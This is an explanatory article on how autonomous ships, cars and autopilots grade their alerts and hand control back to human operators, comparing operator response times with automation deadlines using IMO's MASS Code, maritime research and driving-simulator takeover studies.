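# Graded alerts and operator response when an autonomous system hands control back to a human

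## What it means to hand control back to a human

Automation can steer a ship, drive a car, fly an aircraft or run a chemical plant for long stretches without help, but only under the conditions its designers planned for. When those conditions end, a person usually has to take over. This return of control is called a handover, and the person who takes over is the operator, who may be a driver, a pilot, a ship's officer or a supervisor at a screen many kilometres away. A handover normally begins with an alert, a signal that something is abnormal. Many systems grade their alerts by urgency so that the operator can tell which conditions need only a glance and which need immediate action. If nobody responds, a well-designed system starts a fallback, a state or manoeuvre that its designers chose in advance as safe enough, such as stopping at sea or pulling onto the hard shoulder.

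Handovers are familiar in aviation and process control but fairly new in merchant shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code is voluntary from 1 July 2026, and a binding version should enter into force on 1 January 2032. Ships are a useful case because the operator may be watching several of them from a remote operations centre ashore. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) argue that moving the crew ashore changes the longest time the operator may need to respond, but not what autonomy is.

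### Why automation hands control back

The most obvious reason for a system to hand control back is that it is about to leave its operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers meant it to work. For a ship's navigation system, these might include an area of sea, a maximum wind speed and a maximum wave height. The domain can be narrow. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a concept for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be unmanned only in specific low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. Officers would staff the bridge for the rest of the voyage.

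IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* includes component failures in its definition of a system's domain, alongside geography and environment, so a failed part can put a system outside its domain just as bad weather can. The Code says that each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still inside. When one system is outside its domain, the ship can still continue its voyage in a "degraded state" if, for example, an officer ashore can make up for a weak sensor. The ship should enter a fallback state only when it leaves its operational envelope, which describes what the ship can do with its automation and its people together. A handover is therefore an ordinary part of the design, which is why Rødseth and Wennersberg insist on distinguishing it from a fallback.

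Automation may be unable to resolve a situation even when every sensor works and the sea is calm. The international collision regulations call for early and substantial avoiding action and for good seamanship, but do not quantify either. Porathe (2023) points out in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that programmers must turn these phrases into numbers, and that the right numbers change with traffic, weather and distance from land. Porathe expects that the automation will sometimes need a decision from an operator ashore. Designers may also deliberately leave such cases to people. Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that once a company is paying for an operator ashore, it is usually cheaper to have that person handle some of the complex situations than to automate them all.

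The same two researchers use a ship's autopilot to show what an alert changes. With no obstacles ahead, the operator can leave the autopilot alone. In waters with obstacles, someone must continuously judge whether it is still safe. If the autopilot is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator early enough, the operator can leave it alone again until the alert sounds. The autopilot performs the same function in all three cases. Because the radar lets the operator stop watching it, the person who receives the alert may well have been doing something else.

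### Why the operator is badly placed to take it

An operator is out of the loop when they have not followed events and so cannot act well at once. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the standard account of how this happens. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not automate. One of these is taking over in abnormal conditions, and automation weakens the abilities this requires. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Without practice, the experienced operator becomes more like the novice. Knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall when it is not used. Operators also need time to build a picture of what the process is doing now. Those about to take manual control would come into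 the control room a quarter to half an hour early to do this, but an operator summoned by an alert does not have that time. Since a takeover usually means that something is wrong, it requires more skill than average when the operator has less.

Asking operators to watch the automation more closely does little to help. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She concluded that an automatic system with sound signals has to do the watching, which leaves open who will notice when that system fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. For example, an autopilot that holds its heading by applying a little more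 rudder every few minutes conceals whatever is pushing the ship off course, perhaps until the rudder reaches its limit.

Bainbridge's paper reviews other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Most of its examples come from process plants, but its argument applies readily to ships. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe asks how long an experienced deck officer will take, once ashore, to forget how a big ship behaves in heavy seas, but gives no figure. Under IMO's Code, remote operators should hold qualifications no lower than those of officers at sea and receive extra training and drills. Qualifications show what a person could do when examined. To maintain skills afterwards, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice. The paper's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment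 in training, because they give the operator so little to do.

The operator lacks situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. IMO's Code defines the term in nearly the same way. An officer who sees a radar echo has the first level. Recognising that the echo is a ship on a crossing course, to which the officer's own ship must give way, is the second. Foreseeing that the two will pass dangerously close if neither turns is the third. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, split the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that the system has failed and developing an understanding of its state. A loud enough alert can deal with detection, but a louder one will not help the operator understand the system's state any faster.

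### Four events in a handover

Alert, acknowledgement, understanding and transfer of control are separate events, and people can easily mistake one for proof of another. The alert starts the process. The operator acknowledges it, typically by pressing a button, which shows that someone has noticed. The operator understands the situation when they know enough to act safely. Control transfers when the human's commands replace the automation's in governing the ship.

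An operator can acknowledge an alert by pressing a button within a second or two, out of habit, while still thinking about a different ship. Porathe recounts that in 2019, crew in the engine control room of the cruise ship Viking Sky acknowledged 18 low-oil-level alarms on the morning of the day the ship lost all power near a lee shore.

Understanding is harder to observe than the other three. A computer can log when the alert sounded, when the operator pressed the button and when control passed, but not when the operator understood the situation. Designers can only allow time for understanding and supply the right information. IMO's Code says that crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control, but the clause gives no figure for "ample".

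Rødseth and Wennersberg hold that only one party, human or automation, is in control at any given time. This rules out a period when both steer, or when the automation is designed for the human to be steering while the human is trained to leave steering to the automation. A dedicated control can mark the moment of transfer. Porathe sketches a joystick with a button on top; pressing the button suspends automatic operation, and the stick then controls heading and movement.

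The events do not always come in the same order, and some may not happen at all. A startled operator may seize the joystick before working out the situation, which is dangerous. In Porathe's earlier design, the automation always has a plan and may already be carrying it out when the alert appears, but the operator can override it. An operator who looks, understands, agrees and leaves the controls alone has responded properly to that alert, with no transfer of control. Only some alerts are takeover requests, which require a human to take control.

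### Three levels of urgency, and a ship to try them on

Three labels are enough to describe how alerts differ in what they ask of the operator.

| Level | Condition | Operator's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern | Something is abnormal, but the automation can still cope | Look at it |
| Alarm | The automation will need a human before a known deadline | Assess the situation, then decide or prepare to take control |
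| Emergency | Someone must act at once | Act now; otherwise the automation starts its fallback |

These are working labels and do not come from a standard. Ships, cars, aircraft and process plants each have their own names and number of levels, and the same word can mean different things. In one of Porathe's sketches, an orange border signifies a "warning" that requires no manual action, which would count as a "concern" under the labels used here. Under IMO's Code, abnormal situations affecting more than one autonomous ship should count as alarms, a rule based on the number of ships involved and not on the time left.

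One operator in a remote operations centre could watch several cargo ships sailing autonomously in open water with nobody on the bridge. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships, envisaged up to six ships per operator on the open ocean, fewer in complicated waters and probably only one during mooring. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (July 2026), Krogness describes a Norwegian design in which the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information from each ship. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens change to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes over responsibility for some of them. Practice has not quite reached what MUNIN envisaged. In July 2026 the Marit, an electric cargo vessel built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people on board while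 awaiting final approval.

The operator is dealing with an engine fault on another ship when the cargo ship's radar picks up a vessel to starboard, on course to cross ahead. Under the collision regulations, the cargo ship must give way. The automation plans a turn to starboard that will take it behind the other vessel, and raises a concern because the two will pass fairly close. The operator acknowledges it, checks the planned turn on the chart and finds it sensible. The automation keeps control, and the operator returns to the engine fault while monitoring the crossing vessel.

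Some minutes later, a group of fishing boats comes into view in the water needed for the turn. The automation can find no manoeuvre that clears both the boats and the crossing vessel by a comfortable margin. It can safely hold its present course for a while longer, and it can calculate for how long. The alert rises to an alarm, a step known as escalation. A glance is no longer enough, so the operator passes the ship with the engine fault to a colleague, opens the full view and tries to work out where the boats are heading and whether slowing down would let the crossing vessel pass first. The operator may then give the automation an instruction, such as to slow down, or may decide to take the controls, which means being ready before the deadline.

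Suppose the operator is still considering this when the crossing vessel turns towards the cargo ship. Most of the remaining time is gone, and the alert rises from alarm to emergency. The operator presses the joystick button to take control and steers clear. If no command comes, the automation starts its fallback, perhaps by slowing the ship and then stopping it. Until then, it has to keep steering as well as it can. Porathe insists that automation should never stop steering and hand the ship to an unprepared operator.

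The three levels may not come in this order. If the radar doesn't detect a small boat until it is close, the first alert may be an emergency, and an operator who was busy with an engine fault on another ship has to respond without any earlier warning.

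## How early the first alert must come

To work out how much warning an operator needs, Rødseth and Wennersberg compare two times. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest the operator may need, from the alert, to understand the situation and act safely. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time, also from the alert, before the automation can no longer wait for the operator. The operator may stop watching the ship only while

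T_DL > T_MR

holds for the conditions the ship is in.

Both times are worst cases, so averages can't replace them. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 qualified captains about being called to the bridge. In the most stressful call they could remember, the captains had an average of 8.1 minutes available and took an average of 3.1 minutes to arrive and understand what was happening. Those averages easily satisfy the condition. But some captains said they might need as long as 10 minutes in an emergency, which would be too long if only 8.1 were available.

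The deadline also has to be the shortest of those for the ship's automated functions. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) gives each function its own T_DL and takes the smallest as the ship's. If the navigation system could manage alone for ten minutes but the engine controls for only four, the operator has four minutes.

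While nothing is wrong, T_DL is in effect the minimum time the operator is guaranteed to have if a problem arises. Rødseth and Wennersberg accordingly define it as how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. Once a problem arises, T_DL becomes a countdown. An earlier paper, Fjørtoft and Rødseth's *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (2020), starts the countdown when the automation detects a potential problem and ends it when the fallback has to start. Counting from the alert gives the same time only if the alert sounds at the moment of detection. Any delay in the alert shortens the time the operator has.

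### Why the automation must stop short of its limits

Rødseth and Wennersberg start from the car industry's definition of an operational design domain, which implies that someone must attend to the vehicle as soon as it leaves the domain. If the automation works right up to the edge of the domain and gives its alert there, T_DL is zero. An operator who has been doing something else always has a T_MR above zero, so T_MR exceeds T_DL and the condition fails.

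The alert therefore has to sound while the ship is still inside the domain and more than T_MR away from its edge. This means the automation can safely run without anyone watching only in a smaller region, which Rødseth and Wennersberg call the constrained autonomy domain. They call operation inside it constrained autonomy because the automation is limited to part of what it was designed to do.

Suppose a navigation system can handle winds of up to 30 knots, and the wind in some area never rises faster than half a knot per minute. An operator who needs one minute to take over must hear the alert before the wind reaches 29.5 knots, while a crew that needs 20 minutes must hear it before the wind reaches 20 knots. The constrained domain, where people can leave the automation unattended, is therefore smaller for the slower crew, even with the same ship and software.

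All this assumes that the automation can calculate how close it is to its limits, which isn't always possible. Fjørtoft and Rødseth calculate T_DL by tracing each way a situation could get worse until the fallback has to start. They add up the time each step along the way takes, and the fastest route gives the deadline. They show that this method fails if one of the steps is a problem that the automation may or may not be able to solve, because nobody can know beforehand whether it will need help. They expect this to be typical of systems that use artificial intelligence.

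When a ship's automation is looking for a way past a group of fishing boats, it may be unclear whether the search will succeed. Fjørtoft and Rødseth offer designers two remedies. One is to limit the search, for example to 30 seconds, and alert the operator if the automation has found nothing by then. The other is to make the operator responsible from the start, supervising the automation and ready to step in. Once designers have applied one of these remedies to every uncertain state, each state has a definite deadline. The automation is also easier to test, because the cases it must handle alone are clear.

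The same idea appears briefly in IMO's Code, whose examples of alerts include one for a critical system that "exceeds or is about to exceed" its design domain. By Rødseth and Wennersberg's reasoning, an alert that sounds only when the system exceeds its domain comes too late for anyone not already at the controls. The words "about to exceed" provide for an earlier alert, but the clause does not specify how much earlier.

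### Who is in control in each mode

Rødseth and Wennersberg use the two times to distinguish three modes of cooperation between operator and automation, plus a fourth for completeness.

| Mode | Where it applies | T_DL | T_MR | In control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator exclusive | Outside the design domain | 0 | 0 | Operator, perhaps with help from the automation |
| Operator assisted | Inside the design domain but outside the constrained domain | Above 0, but unknown | 0 | Operator |
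| Constrained autonomous | Inside the constrained domain | Longer than T_MR | Shorter than T_DL | Automation, until it alerts the operator |
| Full autonomy | Everywhere the ship goes | Infinite | No operator needed | Automation |

In the first two modes, a T_MR of zero means that the operator must be ready to act at once. The operator-assisted mode is different because the automation can cope for a while but cannot calculate for how long, so the operator has to judge. Rødseth and Wennersberg let the operator leave the controls for short periods on that judgement, much as an officer on an ordinary bridge might step away to look at a chart. The automation may steer just as well as it does in the constrained mode, but it provides no deadline that the operator can rely on.

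A ship can operate in several modes during a single voyage. Rødseth and colleagues give the example of a bridge that is empty at night in good weather and fully staffed in port. Rødseth and Wennersberg think full autonomy is unlikely for merchant ships, partly because components eventually fail and a person will probably have to restore the ship or salvage it.

The modes also limit how many ships one operator can supervise. A ship in either of the first two modes needs continuous attention, so an operator can be responsible for six ships only if nearly all of them are in the constrained mode. Even then, alerts from different ships may overlap. If an operator needs one minute to take over a ship but must first spend five minutes on another, T_MR for the second ship is six minutes. Rødseth and Wennersberg think it very likely that a remote operator can take over in less than a minute, but they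 assume a control room with colleagues in a back office who handle complicated cases.

### Two ships meeting head-on

Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each close at 24 knots, so if one detects the other by radar at 6 nautical miles, they will meet in 15 minutes. If the avoiding manoeuvre needs 5 minutes, someone must start it within 10 minutes of detection, so T_DL is 10 minutes when the alert sounds immediately. A remote operator who needs one minute has plenty of time, but a sleeping crew that needs 20 minutes would reach the bridge after the collision.

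For any head-on encounter,

T_DL = D / V − M

where D is the distance at detection, V is the closing speed and M is the time the manoeuvre takes. A few variations, all with a 5-minute manoeuvre, show how much the deadline moves.

| Encounter | Time until they meet | T_DL | Operator who needs 1 minute | Crew that needs 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at 12 knots, detected at 6 miles | 15 min | 10 min | In time | Too late |
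| Both at 12 knots, detected at 12 miles | 30 min | 25 min | In time | In time |
| Both at 20 knots, detected at 6 miles | 9 min | 4 min | In time | Too late |
| One at 12 knots, the other stopped, detected at 6 miles | 30 min | 25 min | In time | In time |
| Both at 12 knots, detected at 2 miles | 5 min | 0 min | Too late | Too late |

A designer can also rearrange the formula to find the detection distance a given crew needs, which must be more than V × (T_MR + M). For the sleeping crew and two 12-knot ships, it is 10 nautical miles. Rødseth and Wennersberg think a 20-minute response may be feasible on the open sea, in fair weather and with a good long-range radar. *Learning to Swim* describes one project that would benefit from this, B0 | BZERO, which aims to let a ship with its crew on board sail for eight hours with nobody keeping watch on the bridge.

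The 20 minutes is a rough figure. Fjørtoft and Rødseth had earlier put the response time of an operator who might be asleep at under 10 minutes, which would just fit within the time available in the original encounter. So whether that crew may sleep depends on which estimate is right.

Cars allow far less time for a handover than ships do. Rødseth (2022), in slides titled *Who will be first*, compares a car that detects obstacles at 50 metres with a ship that detects them at 6,000 metres, or about 3.2 nautical miles. The slides give "crew reaction time" as 2 seconds for the car and 12 minutes for the ship. These figures appear to be the time available rather than the time a person needs, since a ship at the slides' typical speed of 30 km/h covers 6,000 metres in exactly 12 minutes, and a car at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in just under 2 seconds. They also assume that the obstacle is stationary.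 If another ship is approaching at the same speed, the 12 minutes become 6, and a 5-minute manoeuvre leaves the operator 1 minute to respond.

The automation can wait after detection before sounding its alert. For the operator who needs one minute, the latest safe moment for the alert in the original encounter is 6 minutes before the ships would meet, when they are 2.4 miles apart. The automation could therefore spend 9 minutes looking for its own solution first. But the operator would then have no spare time if the problem proved hard to understand.

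The automation can also extend the deadline after the alert has sounded. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes using a vision-language model, an AI model that works from images and text, to choose one cautious manoeuvre to follow between the alert and the operator's response. The model may also abstain, and the operator can override it immediately. If the 12-knot ship in the example slowed instantly to 6 knots, the two ships would meet after 20 minutes and T_DL would rise from 10 to 15 minutes. A real ship would gain less because it takes time to slow down, and the sleeping crew would respond too late even with the full 15 minutes.

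### Turning the two times into thresholds

A ship at sea has to compare the two times continuously, along with wind, visibility and the state of its equipment. Braga and Fjørtoft (2025), in *MASS operations in port calls*, propose four states for doing this:

- S1 is normal operation, usually without continuous human supervision.
- S2 is a first warning. A measured value has passed its limit, and the automation requests assistance from the remote operations centre.
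- S3 means that the condition has worsened, and the automation calls for an operator to take direct control.
- S4 is fallback. The ship goes to a safe state, normally because both T_MR and T_DL have passed or because the centre cannot take control.

The ship can move back towards normal operation as conditions improve. Each state has limits for several quantities, and a single value beyond its limit triggers a change of state. The scheme is therefore easy to program and audit, provided the limits are right. Braga and Fjørtoft give sample limits for the first two states.

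| Quantity | S1, normal | S2, first warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind | Below 10 knots | Below 8 knots |
| Visibility | Above 3 nautical miles | Above 2 nautical miles |
| Current | Below 5 knots | Below 4 knots |
| T_MR | Below 20 seconds | Below 15 seconds |
| T_DL | Below 30 seconds | Below 25 seconds |

These limits do not put the states in a consistent order. Braga and Fjørtoft explain that wind above the maximum for S1 (normal operation) might move the ship to S2 (first warning). But the wind limit for S2 is stricter than the one for S1, so at 12 knots the ship meets neither. On a calm, clear day, with 5 knots of wind and 4 miles of visibility, the ship can meet the limits for both states at once. Only the visibility limits separate the states as the scheme intends, since at 2.5 miles the ship is out of S1 and within S2.

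Reading the stricter wind limit as compensation for poorer visibility contradicts the explanation that accompanies the numbers, because a 12-knot wind in clear air would then take the ship straight past the first warning. Such a rule would be sensible, though, since automation that cannot see as far should perhaps tolerate less wind.

The sample limits on T_DL are a more serious problem, because they require the deadline to be short when safety requires it to be long enough for the operator to respond. If the operator needs 15 seconds and the automation can wait only 10, both values satisfy the limits for normal operation, yet the operator will be 5 seconds late. In the head-on encounter at 6 miles, T_DL is 600 seconds, and the ship would fail the test for normal operation because it has too much time.

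Reversing the sign fixes this. If S1 required T_MR below 20 seconds and T_DL above 30, the operator would always have at least 10 seconds to spare. The drop from 30 to 25 may be meant to reflect that the deadline usually shrinks as a situation gets worse, which Fjørtoft and Rødseth say about their own earlier version of the states. But a shrinking deadline is a change for the automation to detect and respond to, and it makes no sense as a condition for staying in a state. Braga and Fjørtoft offer the numbers only as examples, and the four states do not depend on them. However, a ship whose software used the limits as published could report normal operation when its operator had no chance of responding in time.

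### An experiment with late and prompt alerts

Autopilots commonly disengage when they can no longer handle a problem, which may return control to the pilot at the worst possible moment. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) tested the effect of a late alert by comparing three alert times in a desktop simulation. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, each watched a screen on which a blue sphere stood for the aircraft's nose and an orange circle moved up and down. The autopilot kept the sphere inside the circle until, 50 seconds into the run, the simulated aircraft suddenly began to respond differently to its controls. A sound then signaled the participant to take over with a joystick.

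The alert sounded at the moment of the failure in the "exact" condition and 5.5 seconds later in the "late" condition. The researchers chose the third alert time using what they call capacity for manoeuvre, which is how far the controls are from their physical limits. Using a model of pilot perception, they estimated that a pilot monitoring this capacity would notice it changing abnormally 1.1 seconds after the failure. None of the three alerts came before the failure, so the experiment did not test advance warning.

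Eraslan and colleagues measured how smooth the transfer was by comparing the tracking error in the ten seconds after the failure with that in the ten seconds before it. Lower scores mean a smoother transfer. The score was 216 for the late alert, 82 for the exact alert and 26 for the alert after 1.1 seconds. The researchers concluded that the pilot should not take over too late, but might not need to act immediately.

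The finding that the late alert worsened performance is the more believable half of this result, though the score exaggerates how badly the humans did. Participants took about one second to react whichever alert they heard. In the late condition, they took control about 6.6 seconds after the failure. The autopilot was therefore still flying for two-thirds of the scored period, and much of the score of 216 must reflect the autopilot's difficulties.

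The evidence for waiting 1.1 seconds is weaker. Over the rest of the three-minute run, the average tracking error was 348 with the 1.1-second alert and 354 with the exact one, a difference that Eraslan and colleagues do not consider significant. The error was 383 with the late alert and 478 with the autopilot alone. A second experiment used a milder failure and only three participants, with alerts at 0, 6.2 and 10 seconds. The smoothness scores were 209, 203 and 196, with no clear difference.

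The participants were also better placed to react than a ship's operator would usually be. They were looking at the right screen, had practised, and were waiting for a sound that could mean only one thing. They did not have to work out what had gone wrong before they acted, so their one-second reactions cannot serve as T_MR for someone who is out of the loop. The comparison between the harsh and mild failures is more useful, because it suggests that the harm from a few seconds' delay depends on how quickly the system gets worse, which T_DL is supposed to express.

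### The deadline is a prediction

In the condition T_DL > T_MR, T_DL is a prediction. Its value of ten minutes in the head-on example is right only if the other ship keeps its course and speed. Rødseth and colleagues write that designers can model geography, weather and visibility, but that it is generally impossible to know what a person at the helm of another ship will do in a complex situation. They conclude that ships will often need a human operator to limit the risk. That does not fully solve the problem, because the operator also needs time to respond, and an unexpected move by another ship can reduce the time available.

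Suppose another ship is approaching an automated ship on the opposite course and is due to pass half a mile to one side. The automation predicts no conflict, so it does not alert the operator. When the ships are 2 miles apart, the other one turns towards the automated ship, perhaps to avoid a boat that only its officer has seen. The two will now meet in about 5 minutes, and the avoiding manoeuvre takes 5, so T_DL is already practically zero when the operator is first needed.

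The automation may also perform worse than its designers assumed. If they assumed that the radar detects ships at 6 miles, but heavy rain reduces this to 3, two 12-knot ships meet 7.5 minutes after detection and T_DL is 2.5 minutes instead of 10. An operator who needs one minute can still respond in time, but one who needs about three minutes, the average for Wróbel and colleagues' captains, cannot.

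Overestimating T_DL can defeat both the operator and the fallback, which are meant to be separate protections. An operator who wrongly believes there are 10 minutes left may reasonably use the first three to finish dealing with another ship, and then have too little time to respond. In the control scheme of Rødseth and colleagues, the automation keeps control while it waits for the operator and starts its fallback when T_DL expires, so if T_DL is too long, the fallback also starts too late.

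An underestimate usually causes only an unneeded alert, so adding a safety margin is natural. The automation then sounds its alert while T_DL still exceeds T_MR by, for example, 5 minutes. In the head-on encounter, an operator who needs one minute would hear the alert 11 minutes before the ships were due to meet, when they were 4.4 miles apart, instead of 6 minutes before, at 2.4 miles.

Adding the margin means that the automation must assess each encounter earlier, with less information. Suppose it can predict another ship's course only to within 5 degrees. A 12-knot ship travels 1.2 miles in 6 minutes, so it could end up about 190 metres to either side of its predicted track. In 11 minutes it travels 2.2 miles, and the uncertainty grows to about 360 metres. If the automation must alert the operator whenever it cannot rule out a collision, a longer warning time will produce more alerts for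 ships that would have passed clear. It will also produce alerts for ships that were about to turn away, as the collision regulations require of both vessels in a head-on encounter. People who hear many needless alerts tend to respond less readily, which lengthens the T_MR that the margin was meant to protect.

A margin also shrinks the constrained domain. In the wind example, a 10-minute margin would mean waking the 20-minute crew at 15 knots of wind instead of 20. In a windy area, the crew might hardly sleep. IMO's Code does not settle how large the margin should be, because it calls for both ample time and a design that can minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones.

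Graded alerts partly solve this problem. At 11 minutes the automation could raise a concern instead of a takeover request. The alarm could then follow only if the other ship did not turn away, with enough time left to take control. An operator who had already looked at the encounter would probably need less time to understand it. The early concern still interrupts whatever the operator was doing, and an operator with six ships in busy water could receive many such concerns.

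## How long a person needs to take over

An alert is early enough only if it leaves the operator more than T_MR, and T_MR has to be measured in people. Most of the measurements come from driving simulators. In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a mock-up car and reads or watches a film while the car drives itself along a motorway. An alert sounds, perhaps because two crashed vehicles are blocking the lane, and the researchers record how long the participant takes to brake or steer.

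*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, each for one group of people in one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their overall mean was 2.72 seconds.

To see what makes people faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

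| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| More time available before the automation reaches its limit | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| Taking over for the second time in the experiment | 1.00 s shorter |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Alert by sound instead of by a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |
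| Alert that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s shorter |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer |

Each of the last four rows is based on five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is partly physical, since moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Age had no clear effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

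The second-takeover result is a reason to distrust the overall average. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from participants who had just practised. A ship's operator, by contrast, might have gone weeks without a takeover request. Nearly all the experiments also used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone.

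Takeovers on real roads seem faster. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, one of which covered 1,143 takeovers during road tests by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. They take the difference between this and 2.72 seconds as a sign that simulators and real cars give different results. But the people in the cars were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly someone who has been reading would take over.

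Newer work has also made the effect of traffic in the table less certain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover times fell by about 11% with each increase in traffic volume, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that traffic made people slower. Both could be right in different situations, because traffic gives the driver more to check but also makes the situation feel more urgent. A designer should not assume that operators will take over faster in busy water.

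### People take longer when they have longer

In highly urgent situations, usually with a collision eight seconds away or less, the average in Zhang and colleagues' data was 2.25 seconds. It was 3.03 seconds at medium urgency and 3.95 seconds at low urgency. Eriksson and Stanton had found the same pattern in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), which reviewed 25 studies. The four most common time budgets, meaning the time between the alert and the automation's limit, gave these averages:

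| Time budget | Average takeover time | Share of the budget used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 38% |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 51% |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 45% |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 43% |

Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people take back control in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency or time pressure. The drivers needed between about 2 and about 26 seconds. In an experiment by Politis and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average.

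Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating a driver's ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare sensibly checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first, so the recorded takeover time depends on the experiment's time budget as well as on the driver.

This makes it hard to estimate T_MR from any of these studies. When the budget is short, the experiment can't record a long response, because the car reaches the obstacle first. Some participants never responded, and researchers left them out of the averages. When the budget is long, the recorded time includes pauses that a driver in a hurry would have skipped. A better method is to vary the budget and see how short it can get before people start to drive badly. Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews. One concluded that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver,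 and the other that 10 seconds seems adequate. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) reports that many experiments have used a 7-second budget, while Mercedes-Benz gives drivers on the road 10 seconds.

### From first touch to competent control

Researchers measure takeover time up to different events. Some record when the driver looks up, some when the hands reach the wheel, and some when the driver first brakes or steers. Liang and colleagues distinguish physical readiness, such as having hands on the wheel or pressing the manual-driving button, from the first conscious input, and they measure up to the conscious input. Researchers usually identify that input as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues note that drivers take about as long to become physically ready in easy situations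 as in hard ones, probably because the response is largely a reflex. Physical readiness is therefore a poor measure of how long a driver needs to understand a difficult situation.

A driver's first conscious input may still be wrong. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane passes the 2-degree steering threshold as quickly as one who steers clear. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. They studied only takeover time, and they warn that a short takeover time can itself be a sign of danger.

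Two other experiments suggest what happens after the first input. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged each car's speed relative to their own. Their errors in placing the cars stopped shrinking once the clips reached 7 to 12 seconds, but their errors in judging speed were still falling at 20 seconds. In Endsley's terms, participants perceived what was around them fairly quickly but needed longer to get the information that lets a driver project what will happen next.

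In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) studied how drivers in a simulator steered after the automation switched off. Drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane, whether the automation switched off at fixed intervals or because they had looked away from the road. Their control was steadier when the timing was predictable.

| Stage | Time | Clock starts when |
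| --- | --- | --- |
| First braking or steering | 2.7 s on average | The alert sounds or the hazard appears |
| Knowing where the other cars are | 7 to 12 s | The person starts watching |
| Judging their relative speeds | 20 s or more | The person starts watching |
| Steady steering | 35 to 40 s | The automation switches off |

The stages overlap and were measured in different experiments, so their times can't be added to get a total. The times still show how much of the takeover a deadline based on the first touch could leave out. T_MR includes the time a person needs to understand the situation, so it can't end when a hand reaches the wheel.

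Whether T_MR should also include the time until steering is steady depends on what the operator has to do. A driver who takes over on a bend must steer accurately at once. A remote ship operator may only need to order a new heading and speed, which the autopilot then holds. Porathe doubts that operators who have lost their ship-handling skills could manage fully manual control, and thinks such commands may be safer. The 35 to 40 seconds would then matter little, but the operator would still need time to judge the other ships' movements.

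### Why the average is the wrong figure

A 10-second budget must also be long enough for the many operators who take longer than the average of a few seconds. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.84 seconds. The review does not include the individual times, but takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, and a log-normal distribution is a reasonable approximation.

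For a log-normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the time within which a given share of people will have responded is

t = μ · exp(zσ − σ²/2), where σ² = ln(1 + s²/μ²)

and z is the standard normal value for that share, such as 0 for 50% or 2.33 for 99%. Here σ is 0.41, which gives the following results.

| Time allowed | Drivers who would be late |
| --- | --- |
| 4.0 s | 50 in 100 |
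| 4.3 s (the average) | 42 in 100 |
| 6.7 s | 10 in 100 |
| 7.8 s | 5 in 100 |
| 10.3 s | 1 in 100 |
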